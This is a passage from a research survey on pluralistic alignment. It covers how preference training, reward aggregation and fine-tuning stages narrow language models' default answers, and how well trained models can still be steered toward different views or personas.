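Another remedy is to replace the weighted sum with *Tchebycheff scalarization*. This score multiplies an output's shortfall from the best attainable reward on each objective by the user's weight for that objective, and the output whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest is chosen. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the extremes and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the balanced output, so the balanced output is chosen. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends this score over weighted sums for reaching every Pareto-optimal policy. However, *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of resource-allocation problems, reports that a smoothed version handles fronts that curve inward better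 than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when those fronts also have gaps.

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of weighted sums on a language model, Llama-2 7B. Their method represents a preference as a ray in reward space. The ray starts at the point with the highest reward on every objective and runs toward a compromise set by the user's weights. For each weight vector, the first stage of training uses the 100 responses closest to the ray, chosen from those on or near the dataset's Pareto front. For comparison, they also trained models on the responses with the highest weighted sums.

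The researchers ran this comparison on two datasets. The first was HH-RLHF, a standard collection of assistant conversations, whose front for harmlessness and helpfulness bulges outward. Weighted sums could in principle reach all of this front, but responses with similar weighted sums often had very different trade-offs. The selected training data were therefore scattered and overlapped heavily from one weight vector to the next, and the resulting models resembled each other. The second dataset was a subset constructed so that part of its front curved inward. Weighted sums selected no training data from that part, and the resulting models did not cover it.

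The second result shows what weighted sums do on such a front, but not how often such fronts occur, because the researchers had to construct one. Gu and colleagues also blame weighted sums for answers that are repetitive or nearly empty, but their comparison gives little support for that. Such answers made up 36 percent of the output after training on the full dataset, 6.7 percent with a small set selected by weighted sums, and 6.1 percent with a small set selected by direction. Nearly all of the improvement came from using a smaller set of better data.

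### Learning from anonymous comparisons

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what each user wants. In ordinary preference training, the developer has comparisons from many people and often no record of who made which. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) asks what a single model can learn from such data. It assumes that people belong to types, each with its own reward function, and that a person's chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in that person's rewards for the two, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

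A developer who wants one model for everyone must first combine the types' rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only combinations that comparisons can determine are weighted sums of the types' rewards (plus a constant). This is because adding 10 points to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices. Suppose type A gives two responses 0 and 2, and type B gives them 1 and 0. If the developer adds 10 to B's rewards and maximizes the lower of the two types' rewards, the second response wins. Adding 10 to A's rewards instead makes the first response win, although the choice data are identical. The second response has the higher average either way. Shirali and colleagues therefore take the average reward as the natural goal, but acknowledge that how to weigh people is a social question as well as a technical one.

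Standard training on pooled comparisons does not maximize this average. It ranks responses by their chance of beating a random alternative, which poorly reflects how strongly users feel. In one of the paper's examples, every user gives response 1 a reward of 0.5. For response 2, 90 percent of users slightly prefer it and give it a reward of 1, while 10 percent find it offensive and give it −10. Response 1 has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but about 56 percent of comparisons favor response 2, so training favors it.

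More data cannot correct this. If every user preferred response 2 by 0.24 points, about 56 percent of comparisons would also favor it. The two populations produce the same data but have different best answers. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that with at least two responses, at least two types of user and any continuous model of choice, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

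Pooling can also favor a compromise that only a minority of users prefer. Suppose one third of users strongly want long summaries (a reward of 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), one third want short ones just as strongly, and one third slightly prefer medium. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Medium summaries still win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either. Despite this tiny margin, a model trained with a weak enough KL penalty would end up writing medium summaries for everyone.

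The ranking also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These results are calculations from a model of choice, not training runs, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond invented examples.

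Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person already helps. It allows the developer to estimate how much rewards vary across people and to correct DPO approximately. An exact method is possible if someone of every type judges every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a type with reward difference Δ_u picks response 2 are e^(Δ_u). Multiplying over types gives

P(all pick 2) / P(all pick 1) = e^(Σ_u Δ_u),

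so the unanimous cases reveal the sum of the reward differences, and with it the average. The drawback is waste. With ten types who each find two responses equally good, only 0.2 percent of the judgments would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the model directly and converges to the right answer must discard every case of disagreement.

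They tested the exact method on Llama-3-8B with three invented user types who differed only in the response length they preferred. The trained model's ranking matched the true average reward in 71.7 percent of test cases, compared with 67.4 percent for ordinary DPO. For practical use, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabeling the data with the averages. Learning each profile separately therefore helps one model serve the population, and skipping that step causes the harm.

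The average rests on Bradley–Terry's debatable assumption that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. Someone who always picks the same way therefore counts for more than someone who wavers, whether or not the matter means more to them.

### Asking a different question

Developers can also change what they ask each person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a very large population in which each person makes only one choice. If half the population likes caveats and the other half dislikes them equally strongly, every comparison between two responses splits 50–50 on average, just as it would if nobody cared about caveats.

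Choices among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the responses have few, some or many caveats, and each increase in caveats makes a response worth one point more to half the people and one point less to the rest. The middle response then gets about 24 percent of the choices, compared with 33 percent if everyone is indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices among three options are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, provided that rewards are weighted sums of known features and the options vary enough. A developer who knows the distribution still does not know which preferences a particular user has.

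*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly concludes that better statistical methods cannot recover distinctions that anonymous two-way choices do not record. Letting people decline to choose recovers some, but not all, of these distinctions.

### When other users' data help

Even a developer who knows who made each choice may have too few choices from each person to learn every profile from scratch. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyzes a system that learns from all users together but keeps them distinct. User i's reward for response a to prompt x is

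R_i(x, a) = λ_i · φ(x, a),

where φ(x, a) is a list of J features of the response, the same for everyone, and λ_i says how much user i cares about each. The system has to learn both. Kang assumes a fixed, finite set of users, a bounded and closed (compact) set of possible features and user weights, and a unique best response for each user and prompt that beats all others by at least some fixed margin.

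*Regret* is the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response is not that user's best, added up over all rounds of use. Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, the total regret of a simple method that keeps refitting to all past choices never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. Users are diverse enough if their vectors λ_i span all J dimensions, which takes at least J users. Any error in a learned feature then changes the predicted choices of at least one user, so it can be detected from the data. Kang also proves that without diversity, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

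The second theorem appears never to apply. Diversity fails in Kang's sense only if some wrong features and weights predict every user's choices almost perfectly yet recommend the wrong responses. But if the predictions are that close for every user, the estimated reward differences are also close to the true ones, and the fixed margin then guarantees the right recommendations. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset uses only compactness and the margin to get its fast rate, without assuming diversity. The online simulation doesn't settle whether the second theorem ever applies, because its ten users had diverse preferences and their regret leveled off as the first theorem predicts.

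Diversity has a clearer benefit for users who join later, whom the theorems do not cover. If none of the original users cares about warmth, their choices give the system no evidence of what makes a response warm, and this does not harm them. But the system would serve new users badly if they do care about warmth, and more data from the original users would not help. Varied annotators are therefore useful even to a developer who only wants to serve each user individually.

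The following table sets out the conditions, the failures and the remedies.

| Condition | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows every profile, each user has an unrestricted model, and no one's answers affect others | None | Optimize each profile separately |
| The provider can keep only a few models | A good compromise that is no group's optimum never enters the set | Choose the models together, or group the profiles first |
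| Profiles share training data or parameters | Conflicting labels cancel out, and rewards fall | Add responses that are better on every objective |
| A user's benefit is not a weighted sum | No weight vector selects the balanced output | Mix policies if only averages matter; otherwise use a shortfall score or a preference direction |
| Comparisons are anonymous and pooled | Training can favor an answer with a lower average reward, even with unlimited data | Link comparisons by person and learn a reward model for each type; offering three options helps reveal the spread of preferences |
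| Each user supplies little data | Separate learning wastes what other users' choices reveal | Learn shared features from users with varied preferences |
| A user's answers affect other people | The sum of separate benefits leaves those effects out | Evaluate all users' outputs together |

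## How much does preference training narrow a model's usual answers?

A user who gives a model no preference profile gets its default answers. If those answers concentrate on one view, which is called *default collapse*, all such users get the same view. Researchers have blamed preference training for this since at least 2023, with good reason given the mathematics of the training objective. Recent measurements confirm that finished models give much less varied answers than the models they started from, but most of the loss occurs before preference training begins.

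### How a small majority becomes a near-unanimous answer

As the earlier example of a 60–40 split showed, a weak KL penalty can turn a divided group of annotators into a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer. A smaller majority is enough. Suppose 55 percent prefer answer A, 45 percent prefer answer B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The reward gap is then log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and the formula for the best trained model says that

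odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (0.55/0.45)^(1/λ),

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. At λ = 1, the trained model gives A 55 percent of the time, just as the annotators would. At λ = 0.1, the exponent is 10 and A's share rises to 88 percent. At λ = 0.05, it is 98 percent. Even a majority of 51 percent would become 69 percent at that setting.

This happens even when the data and training contain no errors, because pooled comparisons look the same whether one answer is slightly better or people are divided over which is better.

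The match at λ = 1 also depends on the reference model's even split. If the reference model gave A only 20 percent of the time, the trained model would give A 23 percent of the time at λ = 1 and 65 percent at λ = 0.1. So no penalty strength guarantees that the model's answers match the annotators' preferences.

If annotators were evenly divided, the reward gap would be zero and training would not change the odds. But the developer has to estimate the gap. If a reward model mistakenly scores one of two equally popular answers 0.20 higher, training shifts the odds as much as a real 55 percent majority would.

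### Annotators' taste for the familiar

A second possible cause is that annotators like conventional text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) gives evidence for this *typicality bias*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes that evidence as showing that annotators tended to favor responses to which a base model (one trained only to predict text) assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

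The effect on training is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward for a response is its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The trained model's probability for the response is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/λ) · exp(quality/λ).

If two responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a 60–40 split in the reference model becomes 69–31. With λ = 0.05, the split becomes 77–23. The value of α here is only illustrative, but any positive value increases the share of whichever response was already more common.

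Typicality bias would narrow a model's answers even if all annotators had the same taste. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it. It could also make different developers' models more alike, since base models learn from similar text and annotators would push them all toward the conventions of that text.

### The early findings

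Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that models over-represented the opinions of some groups. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made models generalize better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did, but made their output less varied. This loss of variety affected both repeated answers to one prompt and answers to different prompts, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Sorensen and colleagues (2024) argued from other people's results and their own experiments that standard alignment methods might reduce distributional pluralism.

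### How alike are current models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent study, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses per request from each of more than 70 models. It measured how alike the responses were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. For the 25 models reported in detail, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

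Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their answers. If models from different companies give such similar answers, offering users several of them adds less variety than one might expect.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the scoring systems that developers use in training. They collected 25 human judgments for each of 750 responses and each of 500 pairs of responses. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges agreed less with average human ratings when responses were about equally good or annotators disagreed. A model trained on such scores could learn to favor one of several answers that people like equally.

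Some of that drop is statistical. When all the responses have similar average ratings, chance differences among the 25 raters make up more of the variation left to predict, and averages are also less precise when raters disagree. We therefore can't infer from the finding how large the reward models' own errors are, but even small errors would matter with a weak KL penalty.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) critiques the similarity figures in detail. The original study compared its figures with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, about 0.11. But two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and often a length, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief." Those pairs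 had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8.

In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So real responses exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as responses with different ideas do. The stricter comparison still shows convergence, but much less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.11 suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 0.11 as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

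The critique also corrects the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of them and weaving in 3 percent, making weaving one of many rare images. The answers were therefore more concentrated than the two-cluster description implied. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

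Neither team can say whether 90 percent is too high, because people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human metaphors but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both problems by using questions so simple that exact matching is enough and older human data exist. Parikh gave 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, 96 prompts that each asked for a one-word answer, such as a tree, a tool or a fruit, and ran each prompt eight times per model. Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers for trees. When American students answered the same question, 31 percent named oak first.

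Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69 percent of model answers and 36 percent of human answers. Model answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. For example, 14 percent of people named orange as their first fruit, compared with only 3 of 828 model answers.

The comparison is loose because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used their first ones. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have made the models look even more uniform. The students were clearly less varied than the models when asked for a country, as 66 percent of them named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. Naming trees is also very different from expressing political or moral views, so the census is evidence of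 a general tendency, but it doesn't measure how many opinions a model leaves out.

### Comparing models with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, measures the variety of factual claims in models' outputs on 155 topics, some general and some specific to one of 12 countries. Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, but every model's output was less varied than the results of a basic web search. The Danish newspaper B.T. reports in *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026) that the best of the 27 models gave just under a fifth less varied information than Google.

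The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), warns of a growing risk of "knowledge collapse" as people turn to chatbots. That risk could grow even if chatbots are better than last year's, because someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may still see fewer claims. Some of the extra claims may also be false.

Parikh's results over time are less encouraging. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases gave more conventional one-word answers, while several of Anthropic's generation-5 Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. A model could well draw on more facts in long answers while becoming more predictable when it must choose a single word.

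### Where in training the variety disappears

Researchers cannot tell which part of training narrows a model's answers by testing only the finished model. They need copies saved after each stage, which the developers of the open OLMo and Tülu models publish. The only preference training in these pipelines is DPO, which comes after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

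Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks ranging from math to fiction. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The *Think* version, which reasons at length before answering, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety during SFT and only 4 points more during DPO, then regained 4 points during reinforcement learning. The *Instruct* version, which answers directly, lost 38 percent during SFT and another 23 points during DPO.

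Both versions went through the same three stages, so the researchers attribute the difference mainly to the data. Think's SFT examples came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, and the new examples typically restored about 40 percent of the variety that the Think model had lost. Instruct therefore had more variety left for DPO to remove. Turning off the Think model's reasoning did not restore its variety, so the format of its answers was not the cause.

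Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measured the older OLMo 2 with a different method in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They showed a separate language model ten responses to a prompt, one after another, and measured how hard the tenth was to predict, which is easier when the responses repeat each other. They multiplied the result by a measure of plausibility so that random text would not count as variety. On general requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. The paper reports the DPO drop on these requests as significant, but its results list a p-value of 1.0. The drop is almost certainly significant, given an effect of 0.68 standard deviations over 150 prompts.

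Parikh also gave the one-word questions to several open models at each stage and measured the entropy of their answers. For all three studies, the table expresses each change as a percentage of the base model's variety. The last column gives the share of post-SFT variety that DPO removed. The studies define variety differently, so the sizes of their changes are not strictly comparable.

| Study | Model and test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Removed by DPO, of what SFT left |
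|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 11% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 37% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, general requests | −32 | −9 | −1 | 13% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B, requests chosen to invite variety | −23 | −12 | −2 | 15% |
| Parikh | OLMo 3.1 32B, one-word answers | −58 | −6 | −2 | 15% |
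| Parikh | OLMo 3 7B, one-word answers | −38 | −13 | −2 | 20% |
| Parikh | Tülu 3 8B, one-word answers | −25 | −1 | +3 | 2% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes the largest drop in variety in every row. Reinforcement learning has little effect on average, though it can have a larger one on particular tasks. On a set of grade-school math problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's, apparently by concentrating its answers on one way of solving them.

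Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that skipped the other training stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These models kept 93 percent of the base model's variety but solved only 50 to 61 percent of the math problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

### What kind of variety disappears

Some of the narrowing is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives more uniform answers. To separate this effect from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the narrowing remained, so removing errors accounted for nearly all of it. The share that remained was 57 to 64 percent on the grade-school set and other math problems, and 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions.

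No such check is possible for fiction or contested questions. On story prompts, the base model's 16 responses contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. A language model judge still chose the finished models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. The Think model's wording became more varied while the meanings converged, so counting distinct phrases would have shown diversity rising instead of falling.

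Think lost 78 percent of its variety on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that includes contested topics, but Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which perspectives disappeared, if any. A model can score low on variety and still have full Overton coverage, like the model in the earlier example that presents all three street plans every time.

### Did the base model already prefer these answers?

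The large drop during SFT could mean that the examples teach a narrow set of answers. Or the base model may already favor those answers, and SFT may simply make it give them reliably. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue for the latter in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*

They first confirmed that responses from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters were already very similar after SFT and became only slightly more similar with later training. They then fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test or used the images they expected to see. The model still came to clearly favor one image for four of the five topics, a preference it could hardly have learned from the new examples.

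Next they added one metaphor for each topic. If it was the model's existing favorite, it appeared in 48 to 92 percent of responses, compared with 1 to 12 percent if it was the model's sixth most common. The model did not adopt food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the paper's follow-up experiment taught the model an implausible metaphor by repeating it five to seven times. SFT datasets can contain millions of examples, and the paper did not test the effect of a consistent pattern across that many.

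Their more striking evidence involves no fine-tuning. When they asked base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is," Llama gave varied answers. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87 percent of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river. With the same addition, 85 percent of OLMo 3's metaphors and 76 percent of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. Convergence was weaker on other topics, with the most common image for hope appearing in only 29 to 34 percent of responses.

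So a base model can give a narrow set of answers when the prompt makes it sound like an assistant. It may have learned some of this from chatbot output, which is now part of web text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converges more readily because it saw more assistant-like text during its initial training. If so, some of the narrowness that looks like a property of base models could come indirectly from the alignment training of earlier models.

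Parikh's data support the base-model explanation with another method. For each category, Parikh took the six or so most common answers across the 105 models and compared the probabilities that base models gave them. The most common answer already ranked first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT did not make it rank first more often, but it increased that answer's average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

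In at least one clear exception, SFT produced the default answer and preference training weakened it. When asked simply to pick a word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The OLMo 3.1 base model never chose it in 199 attempts. After SFT, "serendipity" was the most common choice, at 14 percent. Its share then fell to 7 percent after DPO and 2 percent after reinforcement learning.

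### How much is due to preference training?

In the available stage-by-stage evidence, DPO removes 2 to 37 percent of the variety that remains after SFT and accounts for roughly 5 to 35 percent of the total loss of variety. Preference training therefore contributes to the narrowing but is not usually the largest cause.

These figures probably exaggerate the role of SFT. Base models do not reliably answer questions, so some of the variety that SFT removes is text that is not an answer. SFT also comes before DPO, so DPO cannot remove variety that is already gone. The Think model might have lost far more variety to DPO if its SFT examples had been more varied.

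The table also doesn't fully separate the effects of the training stages. Olmo 3's SFT examples came from models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had already undergone their own alignment training. If preference training had narrowed those models' answers, SFT would pass that narrowing on to Olmo 3, and the table would show it as an effect of SFT.

The measurements are even weaker evidence about the two mechanisms at the start of this section, which concern human annotators. Much of Olmo 3's preference data contrasted responses from stronger and weaker models, and Instruct's also included pairs judged by GPT models. Such data do not record how people divide on a question. A company that trains a reward model on human choices and applies a weak KL penalty might see much more narrowing. Dierking and colleagues observed that answers narrowed as they weakened the penalty, which is more direct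 evidence that this part of training has an effect of its own.

Which training stage appears responsible can also depend on the measure. Parikh notes that in a study by Liu, the answers of individual models narrowed mainly at the preference stage, whereas in the census, models' answers moved toward those of other models mainly at SFT.

Developers' choices after training the base model greatly affect how much a model's answers vary. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model, but V3.2 went through further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. V3-0324 gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. V3.2 was also the third most unconventional of the 105 models.

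## Can a trained model still take on each view, and do the results resemble a population?

A narrow default would matter little if users could easily override it. Someone who dislikes a model's usual advice about planning a holiday could ask for a different approach and get one. *Steerability* is how faithfully a model follows the view or trade-off that a user requests. In principle, a model can have a very narrow default and still be perfectly steerable.

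### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training that narrows a model's default answers also makes the model harder to steer. They used everyday questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 items that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. It covers the six dimensions of Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism or collectivism, comfort with uncertainty, competition or care, long-term or short-term thinking, and indulgence or restraint.

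For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for twelve runs per setting. They used SFT on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. To test whether the effects would spread to new topics, they held out all questions about work and family and a third of the remaining questions from training.

Each model took three tests on the held-out questions. In the default test, the model chose between the two answers without guidance. In the steering test, the prompt described one side as a principle and instructed the model to answer by it. The recognition test used the same description, but the model only had to identify which answer expressed it. A model passed a question on steering or recognition only if it was right for both sides.

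The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1. The last column shows the results after Dierking and colleagues tried to repair the narrowed models by training them only on recognition questions.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
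| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: default (4 is balanced, 7 is fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows the requested side (7 is fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default starts at 50 percent because each pair of copies begins as the same model and then moves in opposite directions. After SFT, the multiple-choice results were nearly as bad on work and family, where the models followed both sides on only 1 percent of questions. The models had apparently learned to favor a value rather than just particular answers.

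The models stayed much more steerable when writing in their own words than when picking from a pair of answers, where they almost never chose the side that training had opposed. When asked to argue for that side, they scored 5.12 out of 7 on average, down from 6.28 but still clearly on the requested side. A person chatting with such a model would therefore notice a much smaller loss than the fall from 88 to 0.9 percent suggests.

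### Unable or unwilling?

A model might fail to give the opposing answer because it cannot identify that answer or because it refuses to give it. The recognition test distinguishes between these explanations. By the end of training, the Llama models recognized both sides on 11 percent of questions, so at most about one in nine steering failures could be refusals. In the rest, the model had failed to match the answers to the descriptions.

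The models may not have lost any knowledge. Random guessing would match both descriptions correctly on about 25 percent of questions. The models scored 11 percent, which suggests that they often chose the same answer for both descriptions, as they would if SFT had taught them to choose the trained side's answer regardless of the prompt. That would explain why they failed both the steering and recognition tests but could still argue for the other side in free text.

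A model can also be steered toward a view it failed to recognize in the test. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both sides on 88 percent of questions but recognized both on only 76 percent, so on at least 12 percent it followed a view it hadn't recognized.

Whichever explanation is right, Dierking and colleagues were able to repair the narrowed models. They showed the models the training questions again with a description of one side or the other, and rewarded the matching answer. Recognition and steering both rose above 90 percent after relatively few updates, and most of the models kept their trained default. The steering and recognition prompts were worded alike, so part of the gain may come from practice with similar prompts. But the models also became more steerable in free text, which the repair did not train.

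The repair had drawbacks. The default of the model trained toward short-term thinking fell to 35 percent, and about 13 percent of the repaired models' free-text answers were invalid (for example, incoherent or off topic). Still, a developer may be able to build a model with a firm default that users can override.

### Does the same happen with preference training?

The DPO results give the clearest evidence that a narrow default and poor steerability are separate problems. After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini favored the trained side almost completely at every KL penalty strength Dierking and colleagues tried. But it could still follow both sides on more than 80 percent of questions with a strong penalty (λ = 2), compared with fewer than 25 percent with a weak one (λ = 0.05).

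The RLHF results are harder to interpret. Weakening the penalty from λ = 0.2 to λ = 0.001 raised the share of default answers on the trained side from 52 to 92 percent and made multiple-choice steerability fall faster. In free text, though, the models trained with λ = 0.1 ended up less steerable (4.31 out of 7) than those trained with λ = 0.001 (5.38). At λ = 0.1, the default had hardly moved, but 31 percent of the free-text answers were invalid. Some of the lost steerability may therefore come from general damage during training rather than from one view crowding out another.

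Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF with reward models trained on divided judgments. With the weakest penalty, a 75–25 split among annotators moved the default to the majority's side on 93 percent of questions, about the same share as when annotators were unanimous. A 55–45 split did so on 70 percent.

All these experiments used an artificial training signal. Each model saw a few hundred questions on one dimension, and the training always favored the same side, except in some RLHF runs that deliberately included disagreement. Commercial developers train on many goals at once, and few would push a model toward hierarchy or restraint in every answer. Dierking and colleagues say that their setup does not describe deployed models. They also ran each setting only once, so chance variation between runs could explain some of the smaller differences.

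Their one test on real opinions gave weaker results. They took 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities, and trained Llama-3.1 toward one group or the other. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, so a failure of recognition cannot fully explain the lost steerability. Recognition training again helped, raising steerability to 66 percent with the default at 90 percent.

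### Steerability in released models

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared ordinary released models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with their base models. They showed each model several examples from one source, often one person's earlier answers, and had it predict the next. The released models were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. But on general tests of ability, they did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2.

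Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 40.4 percent. But its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. That is equivalent to a fall in the typical probability from 22 percent to less than 2 percent. The released model gave far too little probability to answers other than its best guess.

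This matters little to a user who wants one good guess, but a great deal to a researcher who wants a realistic spread of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of each model, so they cannot tell how much of the change came from preference training. But they do show that steerability can suffer under the training developers actually use, not only under a one-sided training signal.

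### From a thousand personas to a population

If a model can follow any profile reasonably well, a developer could run it once for each of a thousand profiles and treat the results as a simulated population. Xiao and colleagues tested this approach on eight models, using the personality test and human sample described earlier. Each of their 1,144 personas combined 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, hobbies and levels of five personality traits.

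A model shows *persona collapse* when its personas' answers cluster where real people's answers spread out. Xiao and colleagues found it in some form in every model. Coverage, the share of real people with a persona nearby, ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Seven of the eight models produced more clustered answers than people did, and their answers varied in at most 7.3 independent directions, compared with 14.4 for people. Coverage grew only slowly as the number of personas increased from 50 to 1,100.

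The models also dropped much of what the personas contained. When they wrote self-introductions, they mentioned gender in 89 percent of cases and country in 86 percent, but age in only 30 percent and social class in 23 percent. (The researchers searched for keywords, so they would have missed a model that suggested a persona's class by describing a neighborhood.)

How badly a model collapsed depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the middle answer to 84 percent of the personality items, but on 131 moral dilemmas it used a wider range of ratings than any other model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, but all 1,144 of its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the dilemmas.

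### Does faithfulness cost variety?

Xiao and colleagues report a trade-off between following each persona faithfully and producing a varied population. They measure fidelity by the rank correlation between a persona's assigned trait level (low, neutral or high) and its test score. They measure exaggeration by Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of high and low personas divided by the typical spread within each group.

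| Model | Fidelity | Cohen's d | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
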